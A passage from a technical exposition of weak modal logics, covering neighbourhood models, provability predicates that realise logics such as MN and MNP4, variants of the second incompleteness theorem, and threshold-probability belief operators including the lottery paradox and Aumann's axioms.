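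In the other direction, Löb's axiom gives the rule without any help from 4. If ⊢ □A→A, then ⊢ □(□A→A) by Nec, so ⊢ □A by the axiom and ⊢ A by modus ponens. The axiom also gives 4 itself, which *Frame-validity games and lower bounds on the complexity of modal axioms* (2018) calls "a non-trivial exercise". The trick is to apply the axiom to C, where C stands for A∧□A:

1. ⊢ □C→□A, by RM, since C implies A.
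2. ⊢ A→(□C→C), by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ □A→□(□C→C), by RM from line 2.
4. ⊢ □(□C→C)→□C, by Löb's axiom.
5. ⊢ □C→□□A, by RM, since C implies □A.
6. ⊢ □A→□□A, by PL from lines 3, 4 and 5.

So adding Löb's axiom to K is equivalent to adding both Löb's rule and axiom 4. In the models, Löb's axiom holds for every choice of A exactly when accessibility is transitive and there is no infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. Transitivity corresponds to axiom 4, and the rule needs only the second property. If A is false at some world and □A→A is true everywhere, then □A is false at that world, so A is false at some world accessible from it. Repeating this step gives an infinite chain, which the second property rules out.

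*Comparing Payor & Löb* gives Löb's theorem first as a rule and then "as one formula". Moving from one to the other is safe for ordinary provability because axiom 4 holds. But some provability predicates have Löb's rule and lack 4. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) grew out of work on such predicates, and adding 4 makes its logic equivalent to GL.

### What happens if we write RM as an axiom

The comments under Kumar's 2023 post show how easily a rule can turn into something stronger. For ordinary provability, the post lists distribution as the rule "if ⊢ □(A→B) then ⊢ □A→□B". This rule follows from the axiom K and, together with Nec, gives RM. For probabilistic belief, the post uses RM, which Kumar took from Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*.

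When the reader asked for a proof that the rule and the axiom are interchangeable, Kumar answered that we could take all instances of distribution as axioms and use modus ponens. That works for provability, where K is true. Kumar then did the same for RM, taking all instances of (A→B)→(□A→□B) as axioms, "which hold for the reasons in the post", but ended by doubting whether the schema "holds in the same way".

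The rule holds here, but the matching axiom does not. The argument in the post starts from a theorem A→B, which has probability 1, so B is at least as probable as A, and if A passes the threshold, so does B. If A→B is merely true, its probability can be low. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and Anna gives probability 0.95 to today being Monday and 0.1 to rain in Lima. If it is raining there, then "if it is Monday, it is raining in Lima" is true. Yet Anna believes that it is Monday and does not believe that it is raining in Lima.

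As we saw earlier, putting ⊤ in place of A reduces the schema to B→□B, so the reasoner believes every truth. The same substitution in the rule RM is harmless. It gives "if ⊢ ⊤→B then ⊢ □⊤→□B", which amounts to Nec, "if ⊢ B then ⊢ □B", because □⊤ is a theorem.

An omniscient reasoner is unrealistic but not yet contradictory. The contradiction comes from self-reference. Suppose the system can express its own probabilities, as it must for the cooperation proofs, so that the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G with ⊢ G↔¬□G. Here G is true exactly when its probability fails to reach the threshold. Then:

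1. ⊢ G→□G, by B→□B with G in place of B.
2. ⊢ G→¬□G, from the equivalence.
3. ⊢ ¬G, by PL from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □¬G, by Nec from line 3.
5. ⊢ □G, by PL from line 3 and the equivalence, since ¬G implies □G.

The system proves that both G and ¬G pass the threshold. Coherent probabilities for G and ¬G add up to 1, so they cannot both pass a threshold above 1/2. A lower threshold also leads to a contradiction if the reasoner gives probability 0 to everything the system refutes, because line 3 refutes G while line 5 puts its probability at or above the threshold.

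Kumar's theorem does not depend on the axiom schema, because its proof uses distribution only once, on a tautology, where the rule is enough. In October 2024 Kumar added a note to the post calling its framing "somewhat confused" while standing by some of the core intuitions.

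## What comes apart in non-normal modal logics?

In a Kripke model, a reasoner satisfies every principle of the logic K, because a single set of accessible worlds determines everything it believes. To see which principles depend on which, we need models in which some hold and others fail. Neighbourhood models work for any logic with RE. For logics without RE, the models must also represent how a belief is worded.

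### Neighbourhood models

A neighbourhood model has a set W of possible worlds and specifies which basic sentences are true at each one. Each world w also has a list N(w) of sets of worlds, which are the propositions the reasoner believes at w. □A is true at w exactly when N(w) contains |A|, the set of worlds where A is true.

RE holds in every such model because if A and B are true at the same worlds, then |A| and |B| are the same set, so either both are on the list or neither is. Each of the other principles corresponds to a condition on the lists. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (Kogure, 2025) gives the conditions for □⊤, C, P and D, and those for RM and 4 follow from the definition in the same way.

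| Principle | Condition on the list at every world |
|---|---|
| RE | none |
| □⊤ | the set W of all worlds is on the list |
| RM | if a set is on the list, so is every larger set |
| C | if two sets are on the list, so is their overlap |
| P | the empty set is not on the list |
| D | a set and its complement are never both on the list |
| 4 | if X is on the list, so is the set of worlds that have X on their own lists |

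A Kripke model is the special case in which N(w) consists of all sets that include R(w), the set of worlds accessible from w.

Suppose Anna reads two newspapers. She believes whatever follows from either one, but she never combines them. One newspaper says that it is Monday, and the other says that if it is Monday, the museum is closed. Three worlds are enough to model this:

- At a, it is Monday and the museum is closed.
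- At b, it is Monday and the museum is open.
- At c, it is Tuesday and the museum is open.

The first newspaper's claim is true at a and b, and the second's is true at a and c. So the list at every world consists of {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. This list satisfies the conditions for RM and □⊤, but C fails because the overlap {a} is missing. K also fails, because Anna believes both premises but not the conclusion that the museum is closed, which is true only at a.

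C can also hold without RM. If the list contains only {a} and {a, b, c}, Anna believes that it is Monday and the museum is closed, but she does not believe that it is Monday.

Logicians name these logics after their principles, with E for RE, M for RM and N for Nec. EN has RE and Nec, ECN also has C, and MN has RM and Nec. The newspaper example shows that MN does not prove C or K, and the shorter list shows that ECN lacks RM.

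Kogure and Kurahashi (2022), in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics*, proved that the theorems of MN are exactly the formulas true throughout every neighbourhood model that satisfies the conditions for RM and □⊤. Any formula that MN does not prove is false somewhere in a model of this kind with finitely many worlds.

### Logics without RE

In 1992 Fitting, Marek and Truszczyński introduced the pure logic of necessitation, N, which adds only Nec to propositional logic. N is so weak that it proves □A→□B only if B is a theorem or the same formula as A.

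To prove this, we can treat each formula of the form □E as a propositional letter and give it any truth value. Let □E be true if E is a theorem of N or E is A itself, and false otherwise. All tautologies are true under this assignment, and modus ponens preserves truth. Nec adds □E only when E is a theorem, and in that case □E is true. So every theorem of N is true. If □A→□B is a theorem, then □B is true because □A is, so B is a theorem or is the same formula as A.

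N does not prove □(p∧q)→□(q∧p), so a reasoner whose beliefs obey only N may believe that it is raining and cold without believing that it is cold and raining. Kogure and Kurahashi (2026) use the same method in *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* to decide which formulas are theorems of CND, the logic with C, Nec and D.

As we saw, the axiom □⊤ cannot replace Nec without RE, because a reasoner could believe ⊤ but no other theorem. Adding □A as an axiom for every tautology A is not enough either. Take propositional logic with these axioms and modus ponens as the only rule. If we let □A be true exactly when A is a tautology, all theorems of this system are true. But □□⊤ is false, because □⊤ is not a tautology. So the system cannot prove □□⊤, whereas applying Nec twice to ⊤ proves it.

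Neighbourhood models cannot represent N, because they all satisfy RE. Fitting, Marek and Truszczyński instead gave every formula its own accessibility relation. In their models, □B is true at a world if B is true at every world accessible by B's relation. The relations for p∧q and q∧p can differ, so the reasoner can believe p∧q without believing q∧p.

This does not work well for C, which connects the beliefs in three formulas. Kogure and Kurahashi's 2026 paper therefore gives each world a list of formulas instead of a list of sets of worlds. An operation may add formulas to complete the list, and □A is true if A is on the completed list. C requires that the list contain the conjunction of any two formulas on it. Nec requires that every list contain all formulas true throughout the model.

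### Distribution as a rule gives MN

The rule form of K, which Kumar's post uses for ordinary provability, lets us infer ⊢ □A→□B from ⊢ □(A→B). If we add this rule and Nec to propositional logic, but not the axiom K, we get exactly the theorems of MN.

The logic with necessitation and the rule that ⊢ □(A→B) gives ⊢ □A→□B proves every theorem of MN, because the two rules together give RM. To show that it proves nothing more, we need to show that MN proves □A→□B whenever it proves □(A→B). This follows if MN has the reflection rule, by which ⊢ □A gives ⊢ A. If MN proves □(A→B), it then proves A→B, and RM gives □A→□B.

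So suppose that MN does not prove A. We show that it does not prove □A either.

1. By the completeness theorem, A is false at some world w of a neighbourhood model that satisfies the conditions for RM and □⊤.
2. Add a new world u, with any basic sentences true there. Call the enlarged set of worlds W⁺.
3. Let the old worlds ignore u. A set is on the new list of an old world if it was on the old list after we remove u from it. Every formula then has the same truth value at the old worlds as before.
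4. Let the list at u consist of W⁺ alone.
5. The new lists still satisfy both conditions. Each contains W⁺, and each contains every set larger than one already on it. At u this is trivial, because no set of worlds is larger than W⁺. So all theorems of MN are true throughout the new model.
6. A is still false at w, so |A| is not W⁺. Hence □A is false at u, and MN does not prove □A.

At u, the reasoner believes only what is true at every world of the model. We can add such a world to any model, so MN proves that the reasoner believes A only if MN proves A.

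The rule form of K is therefore admissible in MN but not derivable. In the newspaper example, let p be "it is Monday" and q be "the museum is closed", and add □(p→q) to MN as an axiom. This axiom is true throughout the model, and modus ponens, Nec and RM preserve truth throughout the model. But □p→□q is false there, so we cannot derive it.

The two presentations can therefore diverge when we add axioms, including ones that matter for self-trust. Suppose we add □(□A→A) for every A, which Demski calls trust. The rule form of K immediately gives □□A→□A, so if the reasoner believes that it believes A, then it believes A. RM and Nec do not give this. Consider a model with worlds w, 1, 2 and 3:

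- At 1 and 2, the list consists of all sets that contain 1.
- At 3, it consists of all sets that contain 3.
- At w, it consists of all sets that contain at least two of 1, 2 and 3.

Every set on the list at 1 contains 1, so whatever the reasoner believes at 1 is true there, and the same holds at 3. So □A→A is true at 1 and 3 for every A. The set of worlds where it is true is therefore on all four lists, which means trust holds everywhere. Now let p be true only at 1. Then □p is true at 1 and 2, so □□p is true at w. But □p is false at w, because |p| contains only one of the three worlds.

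### Provability predicates for weak logics

If we read the box as provability, these weak logics describe unusual provability predicates. We can translate a modal formula into arithmetic by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences, ⊥ with 0=1, and the box with a provability predicate. The provability logic of the predicate consists of the modal formulas whose translations the theory proves, whichever sentences we choose for the letters. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the provability logic of the ordinary provability predicate for Peano Arithmetic is GL.

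Kurahashi and Kogure have been looking for provability predicates whose logics are weaker or otherwise different. Every provability predicate satisfies Nec by definition. *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (Kurahashi 2022) proves that they share no other modal principle, because the formulas that hold for all of them are exactly the theorems of N. A single predicate can also have N as its logic.

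A given logic may not be the logic of any provability predicate, because these predicates allow self-reference and the diagonal lemma can force additional principles on them. For example, a predicate that satisfies Nec, K and 4 also satisfies Löb's axiom, which K4 does not prove, so no predicate has exactly K4 as its logic. A predicate realises a logic if it has exactly that logic. In that case, self-reference forces nothing beyond the logic's theorems.

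The constructions adapt Solovay's method. For a theory T and a modal logic L, they go roughly as follows:

1. List all formulas that L does not prove, with a countermodel for each, and number the worlds of these models 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Define a computable function h that starts at 0 and searches through the proofs in T. If it finds that T proves "h never reaches i", it moves to i and stays there.
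3. Define a procedure that outputs sentences, and let the new predicate mean "the procedure outputs this sentence". While h is at 0, the procedure outputs the theorems of T as it finds their proofs. If h moves to i, the procedure chooses its further output so that the predicate behaves like the box at world i.

In fact h never moves. If it moved to i, T could verify the move and would prove both that h reaches i and that it does not. Since T is consistent, this cannot happen, and the predicate picks out exactly the theorems of T.

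When A is false at world i, T proves that if h reaches i, then a certain translation of A is false. If T also proved the translation, it would prove that h never reaches i. T cannot prove this, because h would then move to i. So T does not prove the translation, and A is not in the predicate's logic.

This method requires countermodels that arithmetic can describe, so Kogure and Kurahashi first had to find suitable models for each group of logics. They did not have finite countermodels for CND. Instead, they showed that a computer can decide which formulas are theorems of CND, then used this result to construct infinite countermodels that arithmetic can describe.

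The results came in several steps:

- Kurahashi's 2022 paper also realises N4, as well as NR and NR4, where R stands for the Rosser rule.
- Kogure and Kurahashi's paper of the same year realises MN, MNP, MND, MN4 and MNP4.
- In 2025, Kogure and Kurahashi's overview of the programme added NP, ND, NP4 and ND4.
- Also in 2025, Kogure used neighbourhood models directly to realise EN, ENP, END, ECN and ECNP.
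- In July 2026, Kogure and Kurahashi settled the logics that have C but not RE, by realising CN, CNP, CN4, CNP4 and CND.

### Three forms of consistency

Many of these logics differ only in how they express consistency. In normal logics, the axioms P (¬□⊥) and D (¬(□A∧□¬A)) and the Rosser rule (if ⊢ ¬A, then ⊢ ¬□A) are equivalent. With Nec alone, D is the strongest and P the weakest:

- D gives the Rosser rule. If ⊢ ¬A, then ⊢ □¬A by Nec, and hence ⊢ ¬□A by D.
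- The Rosser rule gives P, because ¬⊥ is a theorem.

As we saw for normal logics, we can use RE to derive the Rosser rule from P, and C to derive D from the Rosser rule. Without these principles, the three are no longer equivalent.

In 1965, Andrzej Mostowski published a very simple example of a provability predicate that satisfies P but not the Rosser rule. In Kogure and Kurahashi's version, a sentence is provable in Mostowski's sense if it has an ordinary proof and is not the sentence 0=1. Since a consistent theory T does not prove 0=1, the predicate still picks out exactly the theorems of T. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) gives the original definition, which excludes proofs of a contradiction instead of the contradiction itself.

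Reading the box as Mostowski's predicate, we can check the principles one by one:

- P holds trivially, because the definition excludes 0=1.
- C holds. If A and B are provable, so is A∧B, and a conjunction is never the sentence 0=1.
- 4 holds. If A is provable in Mostowski's sense, T can prove that it is, and the sentence stating this is not 0=1 either.
- The Rosser rule fails. T refutes "0=1 and 0=1". If T also proved that this sentence is unprovable in Mostowski's sense, it would prove that the sentence has no ordinary proof. T would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.
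- D fails, because it would give the Rosser rule.
- RE fails, because together with P it would give the Rosser rule. RM and K fail too, since RM gives RE, and K with Nec gives RM.

A believer of this kind would refuse to believe "0=1" but have no objection to "0=1 and 0=1".

**The Rosser rule without D.** A is provable in Rosser's sense if there is a proof of A and no proof of ¬A with a smaller code. The Rosser rule holds for any provability predicate defined this way. If T proves ¬A, a specific number codes that proof, and T proves that no smaller number codes a proof of A. So T proves that A is not provable in Rosser's sense.

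D need not hold either, even though A and ¬A cannot both have the earlier proof, because Rosser's definition compares proofs of ¬A with proofs of ¬¬A, not with proofs of A. Suppose that the first proofs of A, ¬A and ¬¬A had the codes 50, 70 and 90. Then A would be provable in Rosser's sense, because no proof of ¬A has a code below 50, and so would ¬A, because no proof of ¬¬A has a code below 70. This could happen only if T were inconsistent, but T cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

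Whether T proves D therefore depends on details, such as the order in which the proofs are coded. Arai avoided the problem by simplifying negations before comparing proofs. Proofs of A and ¬A are then compared directly with each other, so at most one of the two formulas counts as provable, and D holds. Kurahashi proved that NR contains exactly the principles that all Rosser predicates share. NR includes the Rosser rule but does not prove D.

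The Rosser rule can also hold without D when the reasoner satisfies RM. Suppose one of Anna's newspapers says that it is Monday, the other says that it is not, and she believes both. Take one world where it is Monday and one where it is not, and put every nonempty set of worlds on each world's list. D fails because Anna holds contradictory beliefs, but RM, Nec and P hold. The Rosser rule holds too, because RM gives RE. Axiom 4 also holds, because both worlds have the same list, so if Anna believes something at one world, she believes it at both.

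### What axiom 4 excludes

For provability predicates, some forms of consistency conflict with axiom 4. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, proved that no provability predicate of a consistent theory satisfies any of these combinations:

- RE, 4 and D
- C, 4 and the Rosser rule
- RE, C, 4 and P

The conflict between RE, 4 and D comes from applying them to Gödel's sentence. The conflict between C, 4 and the Rosser rule requires a different sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that ⊢ S↔□¬X, where X stands for S∧□S. Then:

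1. ⊢ X→□¬X, because X implies S.
2. ⊢ X→(□S∧□□S), because X implies □S, and □S implies □□S by 4.
3. ⊢ X→□X, by C from line 2, since X is S∧□S.
4. ⊢ X→□(¬X∧X), by C from lines 1 and 3.
5. ⊢ ¬□(¬X∧X), by the Rosser rule, since ¬X∧X is refutable.
6. ⊢ ¬X, by PL from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □¬X, by Nec from line 6.
8. ⊢ S, by PL from line 7 and the equivalence.
9. ⊢ □S, by Nec from line 8.
10. ⊢ X, by PL from lines 8 and 9, which contradicts line 6.

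The proof does not use RE, so it holds whether or not the reasoner recognises equivalent sentences. It also rules out D, because D gives the Rosser rule. This is why Mostowski's predicate, which satisfies C and 4, cannot satisfy anything stronger than P. Kurahashi's result also covers weaker versions of 4, such as □A→□□□A.

The conflict between RE, C, 4 and P follows immediately, because RE turns P into the Rosser rule. This result needs weaker assumptions than the usual form of the second incompleteness theorem, which assumes K and 4. K and Nec together imply RE and C, but Kurahashi constructed a predicate that satisfies RE, C and 4 but not K.

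All these conflicts arise only when the box applies to self-referential sentences such as S. The combinations are consistent as modal logics. For example, in a Kripke model with a single world that is accessible from itself, □A has the same truth value as A, so every principle involved holds.

The following table shows how the results relate. Every logic in it has Nec, and "impossible" means that no provability predicate satisfies all of the logic's principles.

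| Other principles | Forms of consistency | Realised without 4 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | P, the Rosser rule and D all differ | N, NP, NR, ND | N4, NP4, NR4 and ND4 realised |
| C | the Rosser rule and D are equivalent, P is weaker | CN, CNP, CND | CN4 and CNP4 realised, CND4 impossible |
| RE | P and the Rosser rule are equivalent, D is stronger | EN, ENP, END | EN4 and ENP4 open, END4 impossible |
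| RE and C | all equivalent | ECN, ECNP | ECN4 open, ECNP4 impossible |
| RM | P and the Rosser rule are equivalent, D is stronger | MN, MNP, MND | MN4 and MNP4 realised, MND4 impossible |
| RM and C (equivalent to K) | all equivalent | K, KD | K4 always brings Löb's axiom, KD4 impossible |

With Nec alone, even D is compatible with 4. An introspective provability predicate can therefore satisfy the strongest of the three forms of consistency if it satisfies neither RE nor C.

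Kogure lists EN4, ENP4 and ECN4 as open, and the 2026 paper does not settle them. One difficulty is that axiom 4 corresponds to transitivity in Kripke models, but in neighbourhood models it corresponds to a more complicated condition that is harder to reproduce in arithmetic.

It is also possible that no predicate realises these logics. RE and 4 already suffice for a version of the second incompleteness theorem, so the diagonal lemma may imply that every predicate satisfying them also satisfies some further principle. For ECN4, Kurahashi's construction at least gives a predicate that satisfies RE, C and 4 but not RM. For EN4 and ENP4, Kogure also leaves open whether any predicate satisfies their principles but neither C nor RM.

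### Why RM cannot replace K in the second incompleteness theorem

MNP4 is the most important of these logics for the choice between rules and axioms. Like the logic of ordinary provability, it has Nec, RM and 4, but it also has P, the axiom ¬□⊥. In his 2019 paper, Kurahashi constructed a Rosser predicate that satisfies RM and 4. It also satisfies P, because Peano Arithmetic proves ¬□⊥ for every Rosser predicate. Kogure and Kurahashi later showed that some Rosser predicate has exactly MNP4 as its logic.

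By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory whose predicate satisfies Nec, K and 4 does not prove ¬□⊥. The theorem fails if we replace K with RM, because a consistent theory whose predicate satisfies Nec, RM and 4 can prove ¬□⊥.

Given Nec, K is equivalent to RM and C together, so RM needs only C to give K. The usual proof of the theorem shows that if Gödel's sentence were provable, some sentence and its negation would both be provable. D rules this out directly, but P rules out only the provability of ⊥, so with P we also need C to combine the two sentences into a contradiction. In the example of the contradictory newspapers, Anna's beliefs satisfy P but not D, because she believes a sentence and its negation but never ⊥.

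So a version of the second incompleteness theorem still holds for RM, but it concerns D. If a predicate satisfies RM and 4, then for some A the theory does not prove ¬(□A∧□¬A). Even RE is enough for this version.

The difference goes back to the early history of the second incompleteness theorem. Hilbert and Bernays's first condition was the rule RM, whereas Löb's conditions include the axiom K. Hilbert and Bernays used their conditions to prove that the theory cannot prove "no sentence is provable together with its negation", which states D for all sentences at once. Löb's conditions also make ¬□⊥ unprovable. Hilbert and Bernays's conditions do not guarantee this, because Kurahashi constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy all of them, and the theory proves ¬□⊥ for any Rosser predicate.

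The improved theorem for P, which assumes RE, C and 4, needs all three assumptions. If we drop any one of them, some predicate satisfies the other two and the theory proves ¬□⊥:

- Without RE, Mostowski's predicate is an example.
- Without C, the predicates for MNP4 are examples.
- Without 4, the Rosser predicates that satisfy K are examples.

For Peano Arithmetic, the predicates for MNP4 also satisfy the rule form of K. If Peano Arithmetic proves □(A→B), then A→B is a theorem, because Peano Arithmetic proves □C only when C is a theorem. RM then gives □A→□B. So if we list the principles of ordinary provability as Nec, 4 and the rule form of K, the second incompleteness theorem does not follow from them, because all three hold for a predicate for which Peano Arithmetic proves ¬□⊥.

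## What survives when the box means "probability at least c"?

The weak logic MN with the axiom D fits an ordinary kind of reasoner, one who believes whatever is likely enough. Let □A mean that Anna gives A a probability of at least c, where c is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, exclusive. Each possible world has its own probability function P, which represents Anna's probabilities at that world. Since □A can be true at some worlds and false at others, it has a probability too, so □□A makes sense. These are neighbourhood models in which the list at each world consists of the propositions with probability at least c.

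### Lotteries at the threshold

P obeys three axioms:

- P(A) is never negative.
- If A is true at every world, then P(A) = 1.
- If A and B are never true together, then P(A∨B) = P(A)+P(B).

Four of the principles follow:

- **Nec.** If ⊢ A, then A is true at every world, so P(A) = 1, which is above c.
- **RM.** If ⊢ A→B, then B is true exactly where either A or B∧¬A is true. These two never overlap, so P(B) = P(A)+P(B∧¬A), which is at least P(A). If A reaches the threshold, so does B.
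- **P.** P(⊥) = 0, which is below c.
- **D, if c is above 1/2.** P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 1/2. At c = 1/2 a fair coin violates D, because Anna believes both that it will land heads and that it will not.

C and K fail. Take a fair lottery with three tickets, exactly one of which wins, and let c be 2/3. "Ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 2 loses" each have probability 2/3, so Anna believes both. But their conjunction is true only if ticket 3 wins, which has probability 1/3, so she doesn't believe the conjunction, and this violates C.

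For K, let A be "ticket 3 loses" and B be "ticket 2 wins". A is true if ticket 1 or 2 wins, so its probability is 2/3. A→B is false only if ticket 1 wins, so its probability is also 2/3. Anna believes A and A→B, but B has probability 1/3.

Raising the threshold to any higher c below 1 does not help, because in a lottery with enough tickets, the probability that a given ticket loses, 1−1/n, is still at least c. If C held, Anna could combine these beliefs one by one until she believed that every ticket loses, which has probability 0. K fails at every such threshold too, because K and Nec together give C.

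This is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer, in *Probabilistic Justification Logic*, present it with 1000 tickets and a reasoner who believes whatever has a probability above 0.99. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999. The reasoner believes that the first nine tickets all lose (probability 0.991), but not that the first ten do (probability exactly 0.99).

### Certainty restores K

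At c = 1, C holds. If A and B both have probability 1, then ¬A and ¬B have probability 0, and so does ¬A∨¬B, so A∧B has probability 1. Nec and RM hold as before, and RM and C together give K.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, prove slightly more generally that if A→B has probability 1, then B is at least as probable as A. They conclude that the logic of probability 1 is normal.

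Certainty still does not guarantee truth. Suppose Anna's probability for the value of a number x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each particular number, she is certain that x is not that number. If x is 1/2, she is certain of the falsehood that x is not 1/2, so the schema T fails. *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (Heifetz and Mongin, 2001) credits this counterexample to Martin Meier.

### What a step of reasoning costs

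Below certainty, we can still reason from two beliefs to a third if we keep track of the error. Let □_ε A mean that A has probability at least 1−ε. In place of K we then have

□_a(A→B)→(□_b A→□_{a+b} B)

Whenever B is false, either A is false or A→B is false. The first has probability at most b and the second at most a, so B is false with probability at most a+b.

Similarly, □_a A and □_b B give □_{a+b}(A∧B). Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* tried to apply distribution to probabilistic beliefs and also ended up with a weakened belief operator.

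In general, P(A∧B) = P(A→B) + P(A) − 1, so the law's lower bound on P(B) is less than P(B) only if B can be true without A. In the three-ticket lottery, B (ticket 2 wins) cannot be true without A (ticket 3 loses), so P(B) equals the bound, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

Suppose Anna's threshold is 0.9, so she believes a statement when its probability of being false is at most 0.1. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, and let Aₖ mean that none of the first k tickets wins. A₀ is trivially true. The implication from Aₖ to Aₖ₊₁ is false only if ticket k+1 wins, so each implication has a 0.01 probability of being false.

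| Steps | Error allowed by the law | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Ten steps use up the allowed error, and Anna does not believe A₁₁, although she believes A₁₀ and believes that A₁₀ implies A₁₁. If the starting point also had an error of 0.01, she could take only nine steps.

The lottery is the worst case, because each step fails in a different situation. If the errors were independent, the probability that all steps are correct would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, after ten steps, and about 0.895 after eleven, so Anna would gain almost nothing. But if all the implications came from one newspaper that is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the total error would stay at 0.01 however many steps she took. The grades do not record which of these cases she is in. (Proof lengths add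 up in a similar way when we grade provability by length.)

Distribution costs nothing when a = 0:

□₀(A→B)→(□_b A→□_b B)

This principle lies between RM and K, because Anna must be certain of A→B, but A→B need not be a theorem. If she is certain that the museum is closed on Mondays, and gives probability 0.9 to today being Monday, then she gives probability at least 0.9 to the museum being closed today. Zhou's *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) derives the matching principle for conjunction: if A is certain and B has probability at least r, then A∧B has probability at least r.

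Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer avoid the lottery paradox in a similar way. Their formulas record the reason for each belief, including whether it rests on a high probability. They suggest letting the reasoner conjoin two beliefs only if the combined reason does not contain two different probabilistic reasons. The reasoner can then combine a probable belief with a proved one, but not "ticket 1 loses" with "ticket 2 loses".

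### Counting exceptional worlds

We can also measure error by counting worlds. Kit Fine developed operators that do this, now called graded modalities, in his 1969 thesis. His teacher Arthur Prior wanted to treat a possible world as a proposition true at exactly one world, so he had added an operator for "it is true in one possible world that". Fine (2026), in *Talk for AiML Conference, 2026*, recalls that the work had little immediate impact but later influenced the Web Ontology Language, a standard for describing data.

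Fine's paper *In so many possible worlds* appeared in 1972. Wiebe van der Hoek later studied the semantics of graded modalities, and in 1993 he and Maarten de Rijke related modal logic to generalized quantifiers, expressions such as "at least five".

In a Kripke model, let □ₙA be true at a world if A is false at no more than n of the worlds accessible from it. □₀ is then the ordinary box, and exceptions add:

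□ₘ(A→B)→(□ₙA→□ₘ₊ₙB)

If B is false at an accessible world, that world is an exception to A or to A→B. A has at most n exceptions and A→B has at most m, so B has at most n + m. When m is 0, the bound for B is still n, which gives □₀(A→B)→(□ₙA→□ₙB).

If N worlds are accessible and Anna considers them equally likely, allowing n exceptions is the same as setting the threshold at 1−n/N. In the three-ticket lottery, allowing one exception sets the threshold at 2/3, so C and K fail for □₁ as they did for the threshold operator.

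However, the number of exceptions □ₙ allows stays fixed regardless of how many worlds are accessible. Nec and RM hold for every □ₙ, but P fails wherever n or fewer worlds are accessible, because even ⊥ then has at most n exceptions. D requires more than 2n accessible worlds, because otherwise A and ¬A could each be false at no more than n of them, making both □ₙA and □ₙ¬A true.

If we allow any finite number of exceptions, K holds again, because the sum of two finite numbers is finite. K would also hold for probabilities if we tolerated only infinitesimal errors, which are smaller than every positive fraction. Ordinary probabilities are real numbers, which rules out such errors, but excluding them by axioms is difficult.

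### Axioms for probability

A logic of probability needs either formulas or rules that can compare or add probabilities. *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1990) uses formulas that express inequalities between weighted sums, such as 2P(A)+P(B) ≥ 1. Its axioms cover propositional logic, the laws of probability and the arithmetic of linear inequalities, and together they prove every valid formula. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. The language can express the exact relation P(A∧B) = P(A→B)+P(A)−1, and the additive law follows from it.

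The economist Robert Aumann proposed a simpler language, with an operator L_r for each rational number r from 0 to 1. L_r A means that A has probability at least r, so the threshold operator is L_c. Aumann wanted to describe players in a game who are uncertain about each other's beliefs. John Harsanyi had modelled such players with type spaces, in which every world assigns each player a probability function. Heifetz and Mongin give Aumann's system in the following form, where all indices lie between 0 and 1:

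1. L₀A
2. L_r⊤
3. L_r(A∧B)∧L_s(A∧¬B)→L_{r+s}A
4. ¬L_r(A∧B)∧¬L_s(A∧¬B)→¬L_{r+s}A
5. L_rA→¬L_s¬A, if r+s is greater than 1
6. the rule RE for each L_r

Axiom 5 generalizes D, and it becomes D when r and s are both c and c is above 1/2. RM is also derivable. If ⊢ A→B, then L_rA gives L_r(B∧A) by RE, axiom 1 gives L₀(B∧¬A), and axiom 3 combines the two to give L_rB.

Still, Heifetz and Mongin proved that the system is incomplete. It cannot prove a simple law of subtraction. If A has probability at least r+s, and the part of A where B is true has probability at most r, then the rest of A must have probability at least s:

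L_{1−r}¬(A∧B)∧L_{r+s}A→L_s(A∧¬B)

(The first part expresses "at most r", because a proposition has probability at most r when its negation has at least 1−r.)

The countermodel amounts to a lottery with three tickets. Let δ be a positive infinitesimal, and let the tickets win with "probabilities" 1/3+δ, 1/3−δ and 1/3+δ. These sum to 1+δ, which is not allowed for real probabilities, but Aumann's axioms all hold because they mention only rational thresholds and cannot rule out an infinitesimal excess. Let A be "ticket 1 or 2 wins" and let B be "ticket 1 wins".

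- A has probability exactly 2/3.
- B counts as having probability at most 1/3, because its negation, "ticket 2 or 3 wins", has probability exactly 2/3.
- The rest of A, "ticket 2 wins", has probability 1/3−δ, which falls short of 1/3.

So the law of subtraction fails here, although it is true for all real probabilities.

Heifetz and Mongin left open whether adding this law to Aumann's axioms is enough, and introduced a stronger inference rule instead. If it is a theorem that two lists of formulas always contain equally many true ones, then the probabilities in the first list have the same sum as those in the second. Given lower bounds for all formulas in the first list and upper bounds for all but one in the second, the rule gives a lower bound for the remaining formula.

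For example, the lists "A→B, A" and "⊤, A∧B" always contain the same number of true formulas, two if A and B are both true and one otherwise. If A→B has probability at least 1−a and A has probability at least 1−b, then, since ⊤ has probability at most 1, the rule gives A∧B probability at least 1−a−b. RM then gives the same bound for B, which is the additive law. With this rule, the system proves every formula that is true in all type spaces.

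### The Archimedean rule

Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, added a different rule to Aumann's axioms:

if ⊢ B→L_sA for every s below r, then ⊢ B→L_rA

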